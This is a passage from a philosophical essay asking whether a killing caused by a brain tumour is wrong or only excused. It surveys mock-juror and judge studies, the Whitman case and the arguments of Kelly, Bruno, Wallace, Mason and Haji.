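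In two experiments published in 2016, St. Pierre and Parente came closer to the right test by asking mock jurors to rate both a defendant's guilt and the morality of his act, meaning how acceptable, justifiable and ethical it was (summarised in Williams, Ledovskyte and colleagues, 2025, *Judging the unseen*). The defendant had a severe brain injury, a mild one or none. In the first experiment, jurors thought the crime more acceptable if the injury was severe, and in a murder case they also thought that defendant less guilty. On the standard view, only the guilt ratings should have changed. However, these jurors knew what the study was about and rated all three defendants. When each juror rated only one defendant, the guilt ratings no longer differed significantly, and the crime seemed most acceptable if the injury was mild. If brain damage made crimes seem less wrong, severe damage should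 have had the greatest effect, so these results are poor evidence against the standard view.

Mobbs and colleagues mention a real case in which a New York surgeon finished an operation and then carved his signature into the patient's stomach. Doctors later diagnosed him with Pick disease, a dementia that can change personality. The experts, the jury and even the patient did not hold him responsible. The patient presumably still thought the carving was wrong, and so probably judged the act and the person separately. But this was an extraordinary act with an obvious medical explanation, and few cases are so clear.

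### Judges and mock jurors

Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, asked 181 American state trial judges to sentence a fictional psychopath convicted of aggravated battery. Some of the judges read expert testimony about a biological cause of his psychopathy. They gave an average sentence of about 13 years, compared with about 14 from the other judges, as Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains* reported. The average real sentence for non-psychopaths who committed the same offence was nine years. So the judges still treated him severely, although real sentences are not an exact comparison for an invented case.

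Aspinwall and colleagues did not find out whether the judges thought the battery less wrong. A later reanalysis of their data found that the testimony made no difference to the female judges. There were far fewer women than men, which makes an effect among the women harder to detect but is also a reason not to generalise from the one-year reduction in sentence.

Several larger studies have found no effect of brain evidence on sentences. Marshall, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2017), in *The role of neurological and psychological explanations in legal judgments*, expected to confirm that such evidence leads to lighter sentences. In two studies, 1,161 people read about a psychopath who strangled another driver after a minor car accident. Some read a neuroscientist's testimony about the killer's brain, and others read a psychiatrist's account of his psychology. The sentences they recommended did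 not differ significantly, and in the study that included brain images, the images made no difference either.

Blakey and Kremsmayer (2018), in *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control*, had 759 people read about an impulsive violent crime, explained in either neurobiological or cognitive terms. Those who read the neurobiological explanation thought the offender less responsible for being an impulsive person than the others did. But they thought he had just as much choice about the crime, and they blamed and punished him just as much. Most of them may have thought, like Morse, that a person can be responsible for what he does with a temperament he did not choose.

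These two studies are less useful for understanding how people judge someone with a tumour than their size suggests. Psychopathy and impulsiveness are lasting traits, and describing them in terms of the brain does not imply that an illness has changed someone. Participants probably saw the tumour in Allen's study more as something that had happened to the defendant.

A brain injury is also something that happens to a person, but in *Judging the unseen* it did not change the sentences people wanted. Williams and colleagues asked 174 British adults to consider a magistrates' court case in which a 22-year-old man had assaulted someone outside a theatre. A third of them read nothing about a brain injury. The rest read that an object had fallen on his head at work 14 months earlier, leaving him impulsive and bad at controlling his emotions. Some of these read that he could have avoided the injury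 by wearing all his safety equipment, and others that he had done nothing wrong. People blamed him much more for the injury if he had neglected the equipment, giving average ratings of 4.4 against 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Yet all three groups wanted sentences of similar severity, averaging between 3.4 and 3.5 out of 7.

Participants did feel more empathy for the man with the injury and took a better view of his general behaviour, whoever was at fault for the accident. But the sample was sized to detect medium effects and could have missed a small one. The study also didn't measure how wrong participants thought the assault was or how much they blamed him for it, so they may have blamed him less without wanting a lighter sentence.

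Another recent experiment found a large effect, though for a language disorder rather than brain damage. In *Mock Juror Perceptions of a Young Defendant With Developmental Language Disorder* (2025), 78% of mock jurors found a young man guilty when they did not know that he had developmental language disorder, which makes it hard to understand and use language, compared with 48% of those who knew. Those who knew also thought him much less to blame. However, jurors do not reach a verdict by judging blame alone, and knowing about the disorder could have changed their view of what had happened or of why the defendant spoke as he did.

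### Less blame and more fear

Lawyers often call brain evidence a double-edged sword, because it may reduce punishment in some cases and increase it in others. Denno (2025) compares studies of real cases from several countries and finds that this is the prevailing view about defendants with brain injuries.

The same evidence can, without inconsistency, make a man both less culpable and more frightening. If he could not control himself when he attacked someone, he is less to blame for that attack, but if he still cannot control himself, he may attack someone else. One judge who read about the fictional psychopath saw considerations on each side and concluded that "these factors balance out", according to the British Psychological Society.

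If people can choose only a prison sentence, the two effects may cancel out, and an experimenter will wrongly conclude that the evidence made no difference. Allen and colleagues avoided this by asking participants to choose a prison sentence of up to four years and, separately, a period of compulsory hospital treatment to follow it. They also varied whether treatment had worked. Adding the average prison and hospital terms shows how long participants wanted to confine each man.

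| Defendant | Prison (years) | Hospital (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disorder | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |
| Psychological disorder, treated successfully | 1.39 | 1.27 | 2.66 |
| Psychological disorder, untreatable | 1.91 | 2.02 | 3.93 |
| Tumour, removed | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Tumour, inoperable | 1.21 | 2.59 | 3.80 |

The man with an inoperable tumour received less than half the healthy man's prison sentence, but was confined for ten months longer in total. The man whose tumour had been removed was confined for about ten months less than the healthy man. A defence lawyer who shows that a tumour caused the crime may therefore help or harm the client, depending on whether the tumour is operable.

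It is less clear that fear explains the extra time in hospital. Participants thought the man with an inoperable tumour about as dangerous (6.2 out of 7) as the man with an untreatable psychological disorder (6.1), yet they wanted the man with the tumour to spend longer in hospital. If the treatment had worked, they thought him the less dangerous of the two. Allen and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a duty to care for him, or may have wanted to keep their distance. Marshall and colleagues also found that a brain explanation made the psychopath in their study seem slightly less dangerous and easier to treat, so fear was probably not cancelling out a reduction in blame there. But Allen and colleagues cite an experiment by Colleen Berryessa in which people who read about biological risk factors thought a defendant less responsible and more likely to offend again. Brain evidence can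 therefore reduce blame and increase fear, but it does not always make people more afraid.

### Opinion and actual culpability

A survey can show whom people blame, but not whether that person deserves it. In Cushman's fourth experiment, a runner called Brown believes that his rival Smith has a deadly allergy to poppy seeds, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. Smith has no such allergy. In one version he is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad also contains hazelnuts, which he is allergic to. Brown does the same thing for the same reason in both versions. Yet 34.5% of the 200 people who read that Smith had died wanted no prison time for Brown, compared with 19.5% of the 200 who read that he was unharmed. With two new groups of 100, the figures were 45% and 16%.

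Cushman's explanation is that a death makes people look for whoever caused it, and once they see that Brown did not, many of them never consider what he was trying to do. Few people would defend this on reflection, because an unrelated death does not excuse attempted murder. People who blame someone less because of a tumour might also be making a mistake, such as the one Morse calls the psycholegal error. A loss of control would be a better reason to blame someone less, and Allen's participants did rate the man with the tumour as less able to stop himself. But they inferred this knowing only the tumour's type and location. The commission on Whitman could not establish a loss of control in his case, even though it could examine the tumour itself.

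People's opinions matter more when a philosopher relies on them. Pereboom expects us to clear Professor Plum of responsibility when neuroscientists press the button, and Wolf expects us to doubt that JoJo is responsible. If most people disagreed, neither philosopher could treat the reaction as common ground, though the conclusion might still be true. Similarly, if people turned out to think a killing less wrong when the killer had a tumour, defenders of the standard view could no longer say that it describes how everyone thinks, and would have to argue that people ought to think that way.

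Research on self-control bears more directly on who is culpable than research on people's opinions does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* gives the example of addiction. If we believe that most adults have the control that responsibility requires, and that some people with mental disorders lack it, scientists may be able to discover exactly what those people lack. But experiments cannot show how much control a person needs before it is fair to blame them. Mobbs and colleagues similarly argue that criminal responsibility is a normative conclusion, and that even the best neuroscience only supplies facts to weigh in reaching it.

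## Is an excused killing still wrong?

Whitman had no justification for the killings. But suppose the tumour had damaged him far more than the evidence suggests, giving him a complete excuse. Would the killings still have been wrong?

Most philosophers think that an excused killing is still wrong. Bruno (2022), who opposes this position, calls it the Standard View in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*. On this view, a person has a full excuse for an act if, and only if, the act was wrong and the person is not at all culpable for it. Bruno lists Richard Brandt, Holly Smith, Baron, Kelly, and Brink and Nelkin among its defenders. In *The Grounds of Excuses*, van Loon (2023) names H. A. Prichard, Strawson, Wallace and John Gardner as philosophers who seem to think instead that an excuse shows the act was not wrong.

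The dispute is only about full excuses, since Bruno accepts that someone with a partial excuse did wrong. The evidence about Whitman hardly supports more than a partial excuse, so his killings were wrong whichever side is right. The dispute matters more for Reed in the tumour version, because the case is invented and we can suppose his rage was as overpowering as a full excuse requires.

### Something to excuse

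People don't ask to be excused for doing the right thing, so an excuse seems to presuppose a wrong. In *The Power of Excuses*, Sliwa (2019) imagines a murderer who drugs you, wraps your fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger. The murderer needs an excuse for the killing, but you don't, because you didn't kill anyone. Baron has said she would rather people judged an action of hers justified than excused, which makes sense if an excused act falls short in some way.

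But an act can fall short without being wrong. In an example that van Loon takes from Lawrence Heintz, a student hands in a paper late and pleads illness. Heintz says that the student and the teacher agree that the lateness was wrong or improper, "or at least unfortunate". That last phrase weakens the argument considerably. A passenger who treads on someone's foot when the bus brakes may ask to be excused because he seemed to be at fault and something bad happened, without admitting that he did wrong. So the argument shows that an excused killing is bad, which is not in dispute, but not that it is wrong.

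The argument that an excuse presupposes a wrong may also prove too much. Van Loon points out that an excuse seems equally to presuppose that the wrong was the person's own, since there would be no sense in excusing Reed for something that did not belong to him. But blame for an act depends on the act being objectionable and the person being responsible for it, so if an excuse leaves both in place, it is hard to see what it removes. Van Loon concludes that excuses do not affect whether a person is blameworthy, and that excusing is something the person who excuses does. That is hard to accept in Reed's case, because if his tumour did overpower him, he does not become guilty when Cole's widow refuses to excuse him.

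*In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) holds that an act's wrongness makes its agent culpable in the way that striking a match lights it. A struck match may still fail to light because it is damp or there is no oxygen. An excuse is like the damp, because it stops a wrong act from having its usual effect on the agent's culpability. This model explains how a person can do wrong and still be blameless.

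Goodrich shows that the standard view is coherent, but an opponent can use the same model to argue that some excuses stop the match from being struck. Goodrich's own theory of excuse requires that acceptable motives led to the wrong act, so it would not excuse Reed, who shot Cole in a rage. The model also works with other theories of excuse, though.

### What Cole could complain of

Cole had done nothing to forfeit his life, and the growth in his neighbour's head did not change what Cole was entitled to. Kelly thinks it morally suspect to deny that someone wronged a victim on the grounds that he was unable to treat the victim any better.

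Cole's complaint makes sense in the tumour version because Reed aimed at him and meant to kill him. The size of the loss can't be what supports this argument, since Cole would be just as dead if a branch had fallen on him, and he would have no complaint against the tree. In the seizure version Reed causes his death, but it is doubtful that Reed wronged him.

A person can also wrong someone without acting wrongly overall. Kelly discusses Thomas Nagel's example of someone who has to twist an innocent child's arm to achieve something morally urgent. Perhaps he should do it, but he can't justify it to the child, whom he has wronged. So Cole's complaint does not by itself prove that Reed acted wrongly.

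However, the comparison with Nagel's example supports the standard view, because the urgent purpose outweighs the child's claim, whereas nothing outweighed Cole's. If Cole had a right not to be shot by Reed, and Reed shot him for no good reason, then Reed acted wrongly. An opponent has to say that the tumour cancelled Reed's duty not to shoot Cole, and with it Cole's right against Reed, but left Cole's right against everybody else intact. That is consistent, but an odd thing to believe about Cole. I think this is the best of the usual arguments for the standard view.

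### Stopping a blameless attacker

The two policemen who shot Whitman knew nothing about his tumour. Even if they had known about it and been sure that it excused him completely, they would still have been entitled to stop him, because he was killing people. According to *Excuse, justification and collapse*, a paper on law and morality, many people think that others may use force to prevent a wrong act, even an excused one, but not to prevent a permissible act. If so, Whitman's killings were wrong whatever his state of mind.

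The paper gives an example that undermines the argument. John comes home at night, hears a crash and mistakes his wife, who is in the kitchen preparing a surprise party, for a burglar. He calls out "who's there", and because her mouth is full of cake, her answer sounds like a threat. The only way out is through the kitchen, so he reasonably believes that he must shoot to save himself. Sally, who knows what is happening, may use force to stop him. But many philosophers would say that John does nothing wrong, because he acts on the best evidence he has. If they are right, Sally may forcibly prevent an act that is not wrong. Someone who thinks that wrongness depends on the facts, whatever John had reason to believe, can reply that he does act wrongly. But that conclusion then rests on a theory of wrongness, and the permission to use force adds no support.

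The seizure version shows the same difficulty without any theory. If Cole's son sees Reed's arm jerk upwards, gun in hand, he is allowed to knock Reed to the ground, even though Reed is not acting. People may protect themselves and others from a threat even if it is not a wrong act, or an act at all.

A better argument concerns what Reed may do to people who try to stop him. In the self-defence version, Reed is entitled to shoot Cole, and if a friend of Cole's tries to hold Reed still for the axe, Reed may fight the friend off. In the tumour version, nobody supposes that Reed may fight off the son who is trying to save his father. An opponent of the standard view can reply that in the tumour version Reed merely lacks a duty to hold back, which gives him no claim on other people. This reply avoids the problem, but it makes saying that Reed "may" shoot Cole hard to distinguish from saying that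 we should not blame him for it.

Culpability might still affect how much force is right. If Whitman was blameless, the police would have had a reason to accept a slightly greater risk to themselves to take him alive. That reason would have been much weaker if the added risk had fallen on the people he was shooting at.

### The patient who recovers

Suppose surgeons remove Reed's tumour and he remembers what he did. He will be horrified, and we would think badly of him if he shrugged it off by citing the scan. The standard view easily explains both reactions, since on that view he did a terrible wrong.

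But Reed would also be horrified in the unloaded gun version, where on many views he did nothing wrong. In a smaller example from Sliwa, you are washing up carefully when your housemate's favourite mug slips out of your soapy hand. You should feel bad about it in a way that would make no sense if somebody else had broken it. Sliwa infers that people with excuses remain morally responsible for what they did. The inference seems too quick, because what Williams called agent-regret would explain the difference simply by the fact that the mug slipped from your hand.

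In the accident case, Reed is horrified that he caused Cole's death. In the tumour case, the recovered Reed is also horrified to remember wanting Cole dead and taking aim. Kelly draws a related distinction. We may feel compassion for someone who regrets the result of an act that was not wrong, but when we feel it for an excused wrongdoer, we are responding to the wrong itself and trying to loosen his connection to it. A friend might comfort Reed by saying "it was the tumour", but "you did nothing wrong" would sound like a kind lie. These reactions give the standard view limited support, since people also feel guilty about things that were not wrong, such as surviving a crash that killed others.

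### Why Kelly separates the two judgements

Kelly's fuller defence begins with the purpose of principles of right and wrong, which is to guide people who may not care about one another personally and to help settle conflicts that selfishness and group loyalty make worse. Principles can do this only if everyone recognises them and can keep them in mind. "Do not kill" meets this condition, but it would not if it came with a list of exceptions for various tumours, phobias and states of exhaustion. Kelly thinks there is good reason to keep the principles general and to allow for people's difficulties by tempering blame.

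This reason alone would be too weak. A doctor's rule of thumb about doses may be useful because it ignores unusual patients, but it still gives the wrong dose for a patient with failing kidneys. Kelly therefore adds moral reasons for ignoring differences in capacity. One is that it would be arrogant to presume to know who is capable of acting morally, and that capable people could reasonably object to being treated as though they weren't. The other concerns victims. To decide whether a kind of behaviour is wrong, she argues, we should ask whether anyone could justify it to the people it affects. Nothing about Reed's tumour gives Cole a reason to accept being shot. Reed ought to have done what a morally motivated person would have done, even if he could not have.

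Kelly compares this with tort law, under which people can claim compensation for harm. A court asks how a reasonably careful person would have behaved, so it may find a defendant liable even if he is less sensible than most people and did his best. The comparison shows that a standard of conduct can apply regardless of a particular person's state of mind, but not that everyone found liable in tort acted wrongly. Kelly herself mentions a rescuer who damages someone's property while saving a life. The rescuer may have to pay for the damage and still deserve praise.

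On Kelly's account, the moral standards apply to everyone who can respond to some kind of reason, even a purely selfish one. This excludes people whose illness has taken away practical reasoning altogether, but includes Reed with his tumour and Whitman, who could plan a shopping trip. Her examples of excused wrongdoers include a soldier who shoots a civilian on orders and a person with paranoid schizophrenia who commits an act of hateful violence.

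Blame, by contrast, depends on fairness. Some people face much greater obstacles to behaving decently than others do. Kelly thinks that a wrongdoer has an excuse when the obstacles were so great that it was not reasonable to expect him to stay committed to morality, and that compassion is then a better response than blame. She does not require that he was unable to do better, because she doubts that anyone can reliably tell an inability from an ability that someone failed to use. This suits tumour cases well, since doctors can rarely say whether a patient could have held back. When people bring the obstacles on themselves, she also asks whether they had a fair opportunity to avoid them.

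*Excuse, justification and collapse* raises an objection to this division of labour. A mobster threatens to slash your face unless you lie in court, and you lie. If we sympathise so much that we don't expect you to refuse, why not say that lying was permissible? Any excuse could turn into a narrow justification in the same way. If it is unreasonable to expect Reed not to shoot, it is fair to ask Kelly in what sense morality requires him not to.

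The paper expresses doubt that anyone can block this move in morality without taking a position on what makes acts wrong, and Kelly has taken one. Her question about wrongness is addressed to Cole and her question about blame to Reed, so the two can have different answers. Her reply is stronger for killings under the influence of a tumour than for perjury under threat. The danger to the witness can be weighed against the lie, and a judge might find that it outweighs it, but Reed's rage gives him nothing to weigh against Cole's life.

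Some people will still object that Kelly has only described how a good person would have acted in Reed's place, and that a good person with a healthy brain is not much of a guide to what Reed was obliged to do. Kelly can answer that no other standard does justice to the victim. That answer will not convince anyone who thinks a person can be obliged to do only what that particular person could do.

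### Strawson and Wallace

Wallace turned Strawson's idea that excuses show an absence of ill will into a theory of obligation. He argued that moral principles can influence what we do only through our choices, so obligations must prohibit choices rather than bodily movements themselves. Someone who treads on your foot by accident has not chosen to hurt you, and so has not breached any obligation to you. In the unloaded gun version, Reed chose to test a trigger, which nobody had forbidden him to do. Wallace treats threats similarly. A clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has chosen to hand over the money rather than die, and morality might not prohibit that choice.

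Sliwa thinks this theory leaves no room for excuses. If the clerk's choice was permissible, he has a justification and needs no excuse. She also describes a witness whom the police frighten into giving false evidence, which leads a court to convict an innocent person. The threats are serious, but less serious than the innocent person spending years in prison, so the witness ought to have held out. He did wrong, but the intimidation partly excuses him. Tiredness and stress can also excuse us without changing our obligations or stopping us from acting intentionally. Sliwa also doubts that obligations concern choices. A parent who promises to collect a child from nursery has promised to collect the child, and a promise only to choose to do so would be alarming.

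Her objections to Wallace are good, but they matter less for tumours than one would expect, because his account of excuses does not cover Reed's rage. Reed chose to kill Cole. If he is blameless, Wallace has to say that he was exempt, meaning that he at least temporarily lacked the general ability to grasp moral reasons and govern himself by them. Wallace describes an exemption as showing that someone who is not generally accountable did an impermissible act, which sounds like the standard view. But Kelly points to another passage, where he says that it does not seem fair to demand that people comply with moral obligations if they lack this general ability. Taken together, the two passages would make the killing impermissible even though Reed had no obligation to refrain from it.

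Perhaps Wallace means that the killing was the kind of act morality forbids to everyone it addresses, but that morality did not address Reed at the time. This would satisfy Cole's widow about the act, but she still could not say that Reed owed her husband anything. Kelly objects that the category is too crude. Someone whose illness affects only his temper still has the general ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. If Wallace instead means the ability to understand and act on the reasons that matter during the rage, almost any wrongdoer can claim to have lacked it.

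### The doctor and the spider

Bruno argues against the standard view using pairs of cases modelled on an example by Frank Jackson. His argument does not depend on a theory of what obligations govern.

In Jackson's example, a doctor called Jill has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which. Suppose C is the cure. If what Jill ought to do depends on the facts, she ought to prescribe C, and she acts wrongly if she prescribes A. She even knows that A is not the best drug. Yet any conscientious doctor would prescribe A, so many philosophers conclude that what we ought to do depends on our evidence or beliefs. A few still hold that it depends on the facts, and reply that a conscientious person may sometimes knowingly do wrong to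 avoid the risk of doing something much worse.

If the majority are right about Jill, reasonable ignorance makes an act permissible. Bruno's example is Iggy, who puts sugar in a friend's coffee with no way of knowing that somebody has poisoned it. Iggy does nothing wrong, and neither does Reed when he pulls the trigger of a gun that a visitor has secretly reloaded.

Bruno extends the pattern to compulsion. Conchita, the only doctor on duty, has an intense phobia of spiders. A patient has a seizure and may suffer brain damage without medicine, but she finds a spider on the vial. She knows it is harmless, but an overwhelming urge makes her recoil, and the patient does not get the medicine. Defenders of the standard view say that she ought to have given it to him but has a full excuse for not doing so.

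Suppose a second cabinet, with no spider in it, holds a medicine that will weaken the seizure and remove the danger of brain damage, but will leave the patient with sore muscles for a few days. Bruno thinks any sensible adviser would tell Conchita to use it, because if she wastes time struggling with the spider, the patient may get nothing. So it is not wrong for her to leave the better medicine where it is. But it would be quite wrong for a doctor without the phobia to leave it there just to avoid brushing off a spider. The phobia is the only difference between the two doctors, so it must have changed what Conchita was permitted to do, not merely whether she was to blame.

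One objection is that she should have pulled herself together and picked up the vial. Bruno replies that if she could have done so with the second cabinet there, she could also have done so without it. She would then have been somewhat to blame in the original story, so it would no longer be an example of a full excuse.

He tells a parallel story about threats. Gangsters will beat up a shopkeeper, Dudley, unless he fires one of his employees and hires a relative of theirs. One employee, Ralph, is an excellent worker whose family depends on his wages. Another, Ollie, is mediocre and comes from a wealthy family. Dudley would act wrongly by firing either of them without the threat, but the threat makes it permissible to fire Ollie.

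The obvious reply is that a threat is a reason for giving in, which sometimes makes giving in permissible, and also an excuse when that reason is not quite strong enough to make it permissible. Bruno illustrates this with invented weights. The threat counts for 30 in favour of giving in, and it fully excuses Dudley if the reasons for resisting outweigh it by no more than 15. The last row below adds another invented figure to his.

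| What the gangsters demand | Reasons against | Balance with the threat | Verdict on this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Ollie | 20 | 10 in favour | Permissible |
| Fire Ralph | 40 | 10 against | Wrong, with a full excuse |
| Kill Ralph | 1,000 | 970 against | Wrong, and Dudley is to blame |

Bruno concedes that the reply is consistent, but he thinks it makes the standard view much less appealing, because no class of considerations affects only blame and full excuses apply only in a narrow range of cases between the permissible and the culpable. He suggests that we may not need full excuses even in those cases. Perhaps Dudley is a little to blame for firing Ralph, but most of us would have done the same and are badly placed to reproach him.

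A tumour is a better case for defenders of the standard view than Dudley's threat is. Dudley has reason to avoid a beating, so the threat affects what he is permitted to do. Reed's rage gives him no reason to shoot Cole, so it bears only on whether he is excused.

Bruno suggests that some facts switch off a reason without being a reason for anything. Conchita's phobia doesn't count in favour of leaving the patient untreated, but it means that the medicine's healing properties no longer require her to pick up that vial. On Bruno's alternative theory, excuses are facts about the agent that work in this way, whereas justifications are reasons that favoured the act. He can thus keep Austin's distinction while holding that a completely blameless person did nothing impermissible. But the theory also implies that a sufficiently severe tumour could switch off the requirement that Reed not kill Cole,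 which is much harder to believe than that Conchita need not pick up the vial.

### How far the argument reaches a tumour

Conchita knows about her phobia and can plan around it. To make Reed's case as similar as possible, we can suppose that his doctors have told him about the tumour and warned him that he flies into dangerous rages when he sees Cole. He has promised to meet Cole on Saturday to settle the matter of the wall. The best outcome is that he goes and keeps his temper, the second best is that he stays at home and breaks his promise, and the worst is that he goes and shoots Cole.

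Reed should obviously stay at home. A healthy man who broke the promise for no reason would do Cole a minor wrong, so the tumour has changed what Reed may do, as Bruno says. But it has only made it permissible to miss an appointment. In Bruno's own cases, too, the impairment makes the second-best option permissible, never the worst. To show that Conchita did nothing wrong when there was no second cabinet, Bruno needs a further premise, that people are not obliged to do what they cannot do. He uses this premise to explain cases in which a phobia or a loss of control makes the right act impossible. But the pair of cases does not establish it, and he says the two cases do not strictly refute the standard view.

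In the original tumour version, Reed does not know that he is ill, which makes matters worse for Bruno. Bruno and others take Jackson's example to show that our duties depend on our evidence or beliefs. All Reed's evidence told him that he was an ordinary man who could keep his temper. If duties follow evidence, an undiscovered tumour does not change them. So the principle that clears Reed of wrongdoing over the reloaded gun also implies that he acted wrongly when he shot Cole in a rage. Bruno could reply that inability cancels a duty whether or not anybody knows about it, but then Jackson's example would not support his argument.

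Bruno's question about the adviser leads to a similar result. A fully informed adviser would tell Reed to go to hospital and lock the gun away. She would not tell him that he may shoot Cole if the rage becomes strong enough.

Most real patients are somewhere between knowing and not knowing. Bruno describes a kindergarten teacher, Emily, who has slept badly for days and whose bicycle broke down that morning. A child throws a toy at her and she screams until the child cries. Bruno thinks she is completely blameless only if she really lost control at the last moment and had no sufficient reason to step outside earlier and calm down. If both are true, he holds, she did nothing wrong at any point.

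The same treatment of Reed gives a strange result if he kept the gun in the hall despite the warning signs and then lost control completely. Bruno's reasoning implies that Reed was wrong to leave the gun there but that the shooting itself was not wrong, so Cole's widow could complain only about where he kept the gun. Whitman's knowledge of his violent impulses likewise gave him a duty to take precautions that other rifle owners did not need to take, and there is no sign that it removed any duty he already had.

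Illness can also excuse people who were able to hold back. *Excuse, justification and collapse* describes a woman who believes, because of a paranoid conspiracy theory, that a politician abuses children, and hates him for it. She could report him to the authorities, but she thinks they are corrupt too, so she kills him. She is so out of touch with reality that she deserves an excuse, although she chose to kill him and could have avoided it. Her excuse therefore can't rest on an inability to hold back, or on her evidence, which doesn't support what she believes.

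Bruno could respond in two ways. He accepts that some people are so impaired that nobody can sensibly call their actions wrong, and he could count the psychotic woman among them. But she plans, weighs alternatives and would be insulted to hear that the killing was not really her act. He could instead say that she has only a partial excuse, but that means holding her somewhat to blame for her delusions. Defenders of the standard view can simply say that she did something dreadful and wrong, and that it is not her fault.

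### Defining wrongness by blame

Some philosophers think that wrongness and blame are connected by definition. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill said that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to suffer for it, if not by law then through other people's opinion or his own conscience. Allan Gibbard, John Skorupski and Stephen Darwall have defended more recent versions of this view. Gibbard holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for impartial people to be angry with him.

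Defining wrongness in terms of blame is attractive because we understand guilt and anger quite well, while wrongness is obscure. But if "wrong" simply meant "deserving of blame", no excused act could be wrong, and the standard view that an excused killing is wrong but not blameworthy would be a contradiction. So these definitions need a clause about excuses. In *Morality and Blame*, Mason (2023) defines an act as wrong if it breaks standards that the agent would be blameworthy for breaking without a moral excuse. "Blameworthy" here means that guilt, resentment or indignation would be a fitting response.

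To apply this definition to the tumour version, we imagine Reed breaking the same standard with no excuse. That is the malice version, where he is plainly blameworthy. So the shooting was wrong in the tumour version too, even if nobody should blame him. The definition also explains why murder is a more serious wrong than theft, even when the murderer has an excuse. Stronger blame would be fitting for an unexcused murder than for an unexcused theft.

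Rossi (2016) argues that definitions of this kind turn out false or circular when we try to make them account for excuses. He criticises the formula that an act is wrong if and only if the person is either excused or blameworthy for it. Suppose that Reed shuts his garden gate during a rage caused by the tumour. If "excused" means only that his illness had taken away his control, then he is excused for shutting the gate, and the formula falsely implies that shutting it was wrong. We could avoid this by saying that people have excuses only for wrong acts, but then the definition would be circular, because it would use "wrong" to explain what "wrong" means.

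Mason's version gives a better account of the gate case. If Reed shut the gate without an excuse, nobody would blame him, so shutting it is not wrong. Mason also does not define excuses as applying only to wrongs. For him, an excuse shows that the person did not meet the conditions of responsibility for a particular act, and people can meet or fail to meet those conditions whether the act is good or bad.

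The definition might still be circular because of the emotions it relies on. If indignation is just the feeling that somebody has done wrong, and is fitting when that feeling is accurate, then the definition says that wrong acts are the ones it is accurate to think wrong. Mason replies that accuracy is only part of what makes an emotion fitting. Fear can represent a danger correctly and still be out of proportion, because it grips a person's attention and drives him to flee more strongly than the danger warrants. Indignation likewise includes an urge to make the offender feel guilty and make amends, and Mason argues that we can describe this urge without using the idea of moral wrong. Rossi's dilemma therefore seems to defeat the simple formula but not Mason's.

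But Mason's definition supports the standard view less than it seems to. Under this definition, wrong acts break certain standards, but what those standards govern is left open. Wallace could accept the definition and hold that the standards govern choices, in which case an accidental killing does not break them. The definition therefore allows for excused wrongs but does not settle which acts are excused wrongs.

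Mason treats exemptions differently from excuses. He thinks that a toddler who hits his mother, or a woman who strikes her partner while sleepwalking, does nothing wrong. He argues that people are subject to moral requirements only if we can legitimately demand that they comply, and that we cannot legitimately demand this of the toddler or the sleepwalker. The definition gives the same answer, because taking away a particular excuse would still leave the toddler a toddler, and so not blameworthy. Mason also counts certain mental illnesses and brain disorders, such as late-stage Alzheimer's disease, as exemptions.

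Whether a tumour patient did wrong then depends on how much of his conduct the illness affects. If Reed's tumour affects only his temper with Cole, he has an excuse, but the shooting was wrong. If it has damaged his reasoning and self-control generally, he is exempt, and the shooting was not wrong. Mason allows people to be exempt for a limited time, as the sleepwalker is until she wakes, so even an hour of complete breakdown might exempt someone. The Swiss patient with the glioblastoma injured a nurse while he was very ill. If the experts were right that he was not responsible at all, and the disease had impaired him generally, Mason's definition implies that he did not act wrongly. Kelly would say that he did, as long as he could respond to reasons of any sort. The nurse's injury and her objections to what he did to her would be the same in either case.

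## Was it wrong if the person could not have done otherwise?

Bruno's story about the doctor with the spider phobia did not show by itself that a full excuse cancels wrongness. He also needed the principle that "ought implies can". Someone who accepts this principle can argue quite directly that Reed did nothing wrong when he shot Cole in the tumour version:

1. An act is wrong only if the person ought not to do it.
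2. A person ought not to do something only if he can refrain from doing it.
3. The tumour made it impossible for Reed to refrain from shooting Cole.
4. So the shooting was not wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and none of them looks foolish. It seems unfair to tell a lifeguard with two broken arms that she ought to swim out to a drowning man, and just as unfair to tell a man that he ought to stop doing something he cannot stop doing. Anyone who still thinks the shooting was wrong has to find a fault in one of the first three steps.

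### Haji's argument

The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji has developed arguments of this kind since the 1990s, although his subject is determinism and not disease. Determinism is the thesis that at any instant only one future is compatible with the state of the universe and the laws of nature. Haji (2021), in *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness*, relies on two principles about any person S and any act A:

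- **Ought implies can.** If S is obliged to do A, S can do A.
- **Equivalence.** S is obliged to refrain from A if, and only if, A is impermissible for S.

Equivalence and "ought implies can" together entail that if A is impermissible for S, S can avoid doing A. Suppose that shooting Cole was impermissible for Reed. Then Reed was obliged to refrain, by Equivalence, and so was able to refrain, by "ought implies can". So if he was unable to refrain, the shooting was not impermissible, which is the conclusion of the argument about the tumour.

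Haji thinks determinism would put everybody in this position. If determinism is true, whatever people do follows from the distant past and the laws of nature, which nobody controls. On one understanding of "can", nobody can then do anything except what they actually do. Haji infers that nothing would be impermissible. He adds that nothing would be obligatory either, because it is impermissible to fail to fulfil an obligation.

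Haji holds that people are permitted to do only what they can do. If an act is permissible but not obligatory, refraining from it is permissible too, so the person must be able to refrain. He therefore calls an unavoidable act "amoral", meaning that it is not required, allowed or forbidden. In his example, Jones steals some pears while Black watches, ready to force him to steal if he shows any sign of holding back. Jones steals without any help, so Black does nothing. Many philosophers blame Jones although he could not have avoided the theft. Haji argues that even if they are right about blame, the theft itself was amoral.

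Haji's view makes the argument about the tumour easier to accept in one respect, because it avoids the strange-sounding claim that Reed "may" shoot Cole if his rage is strong enough. On this view, the tumour would remove the prohibition on shooting Cole without giving Reed permission to do it.

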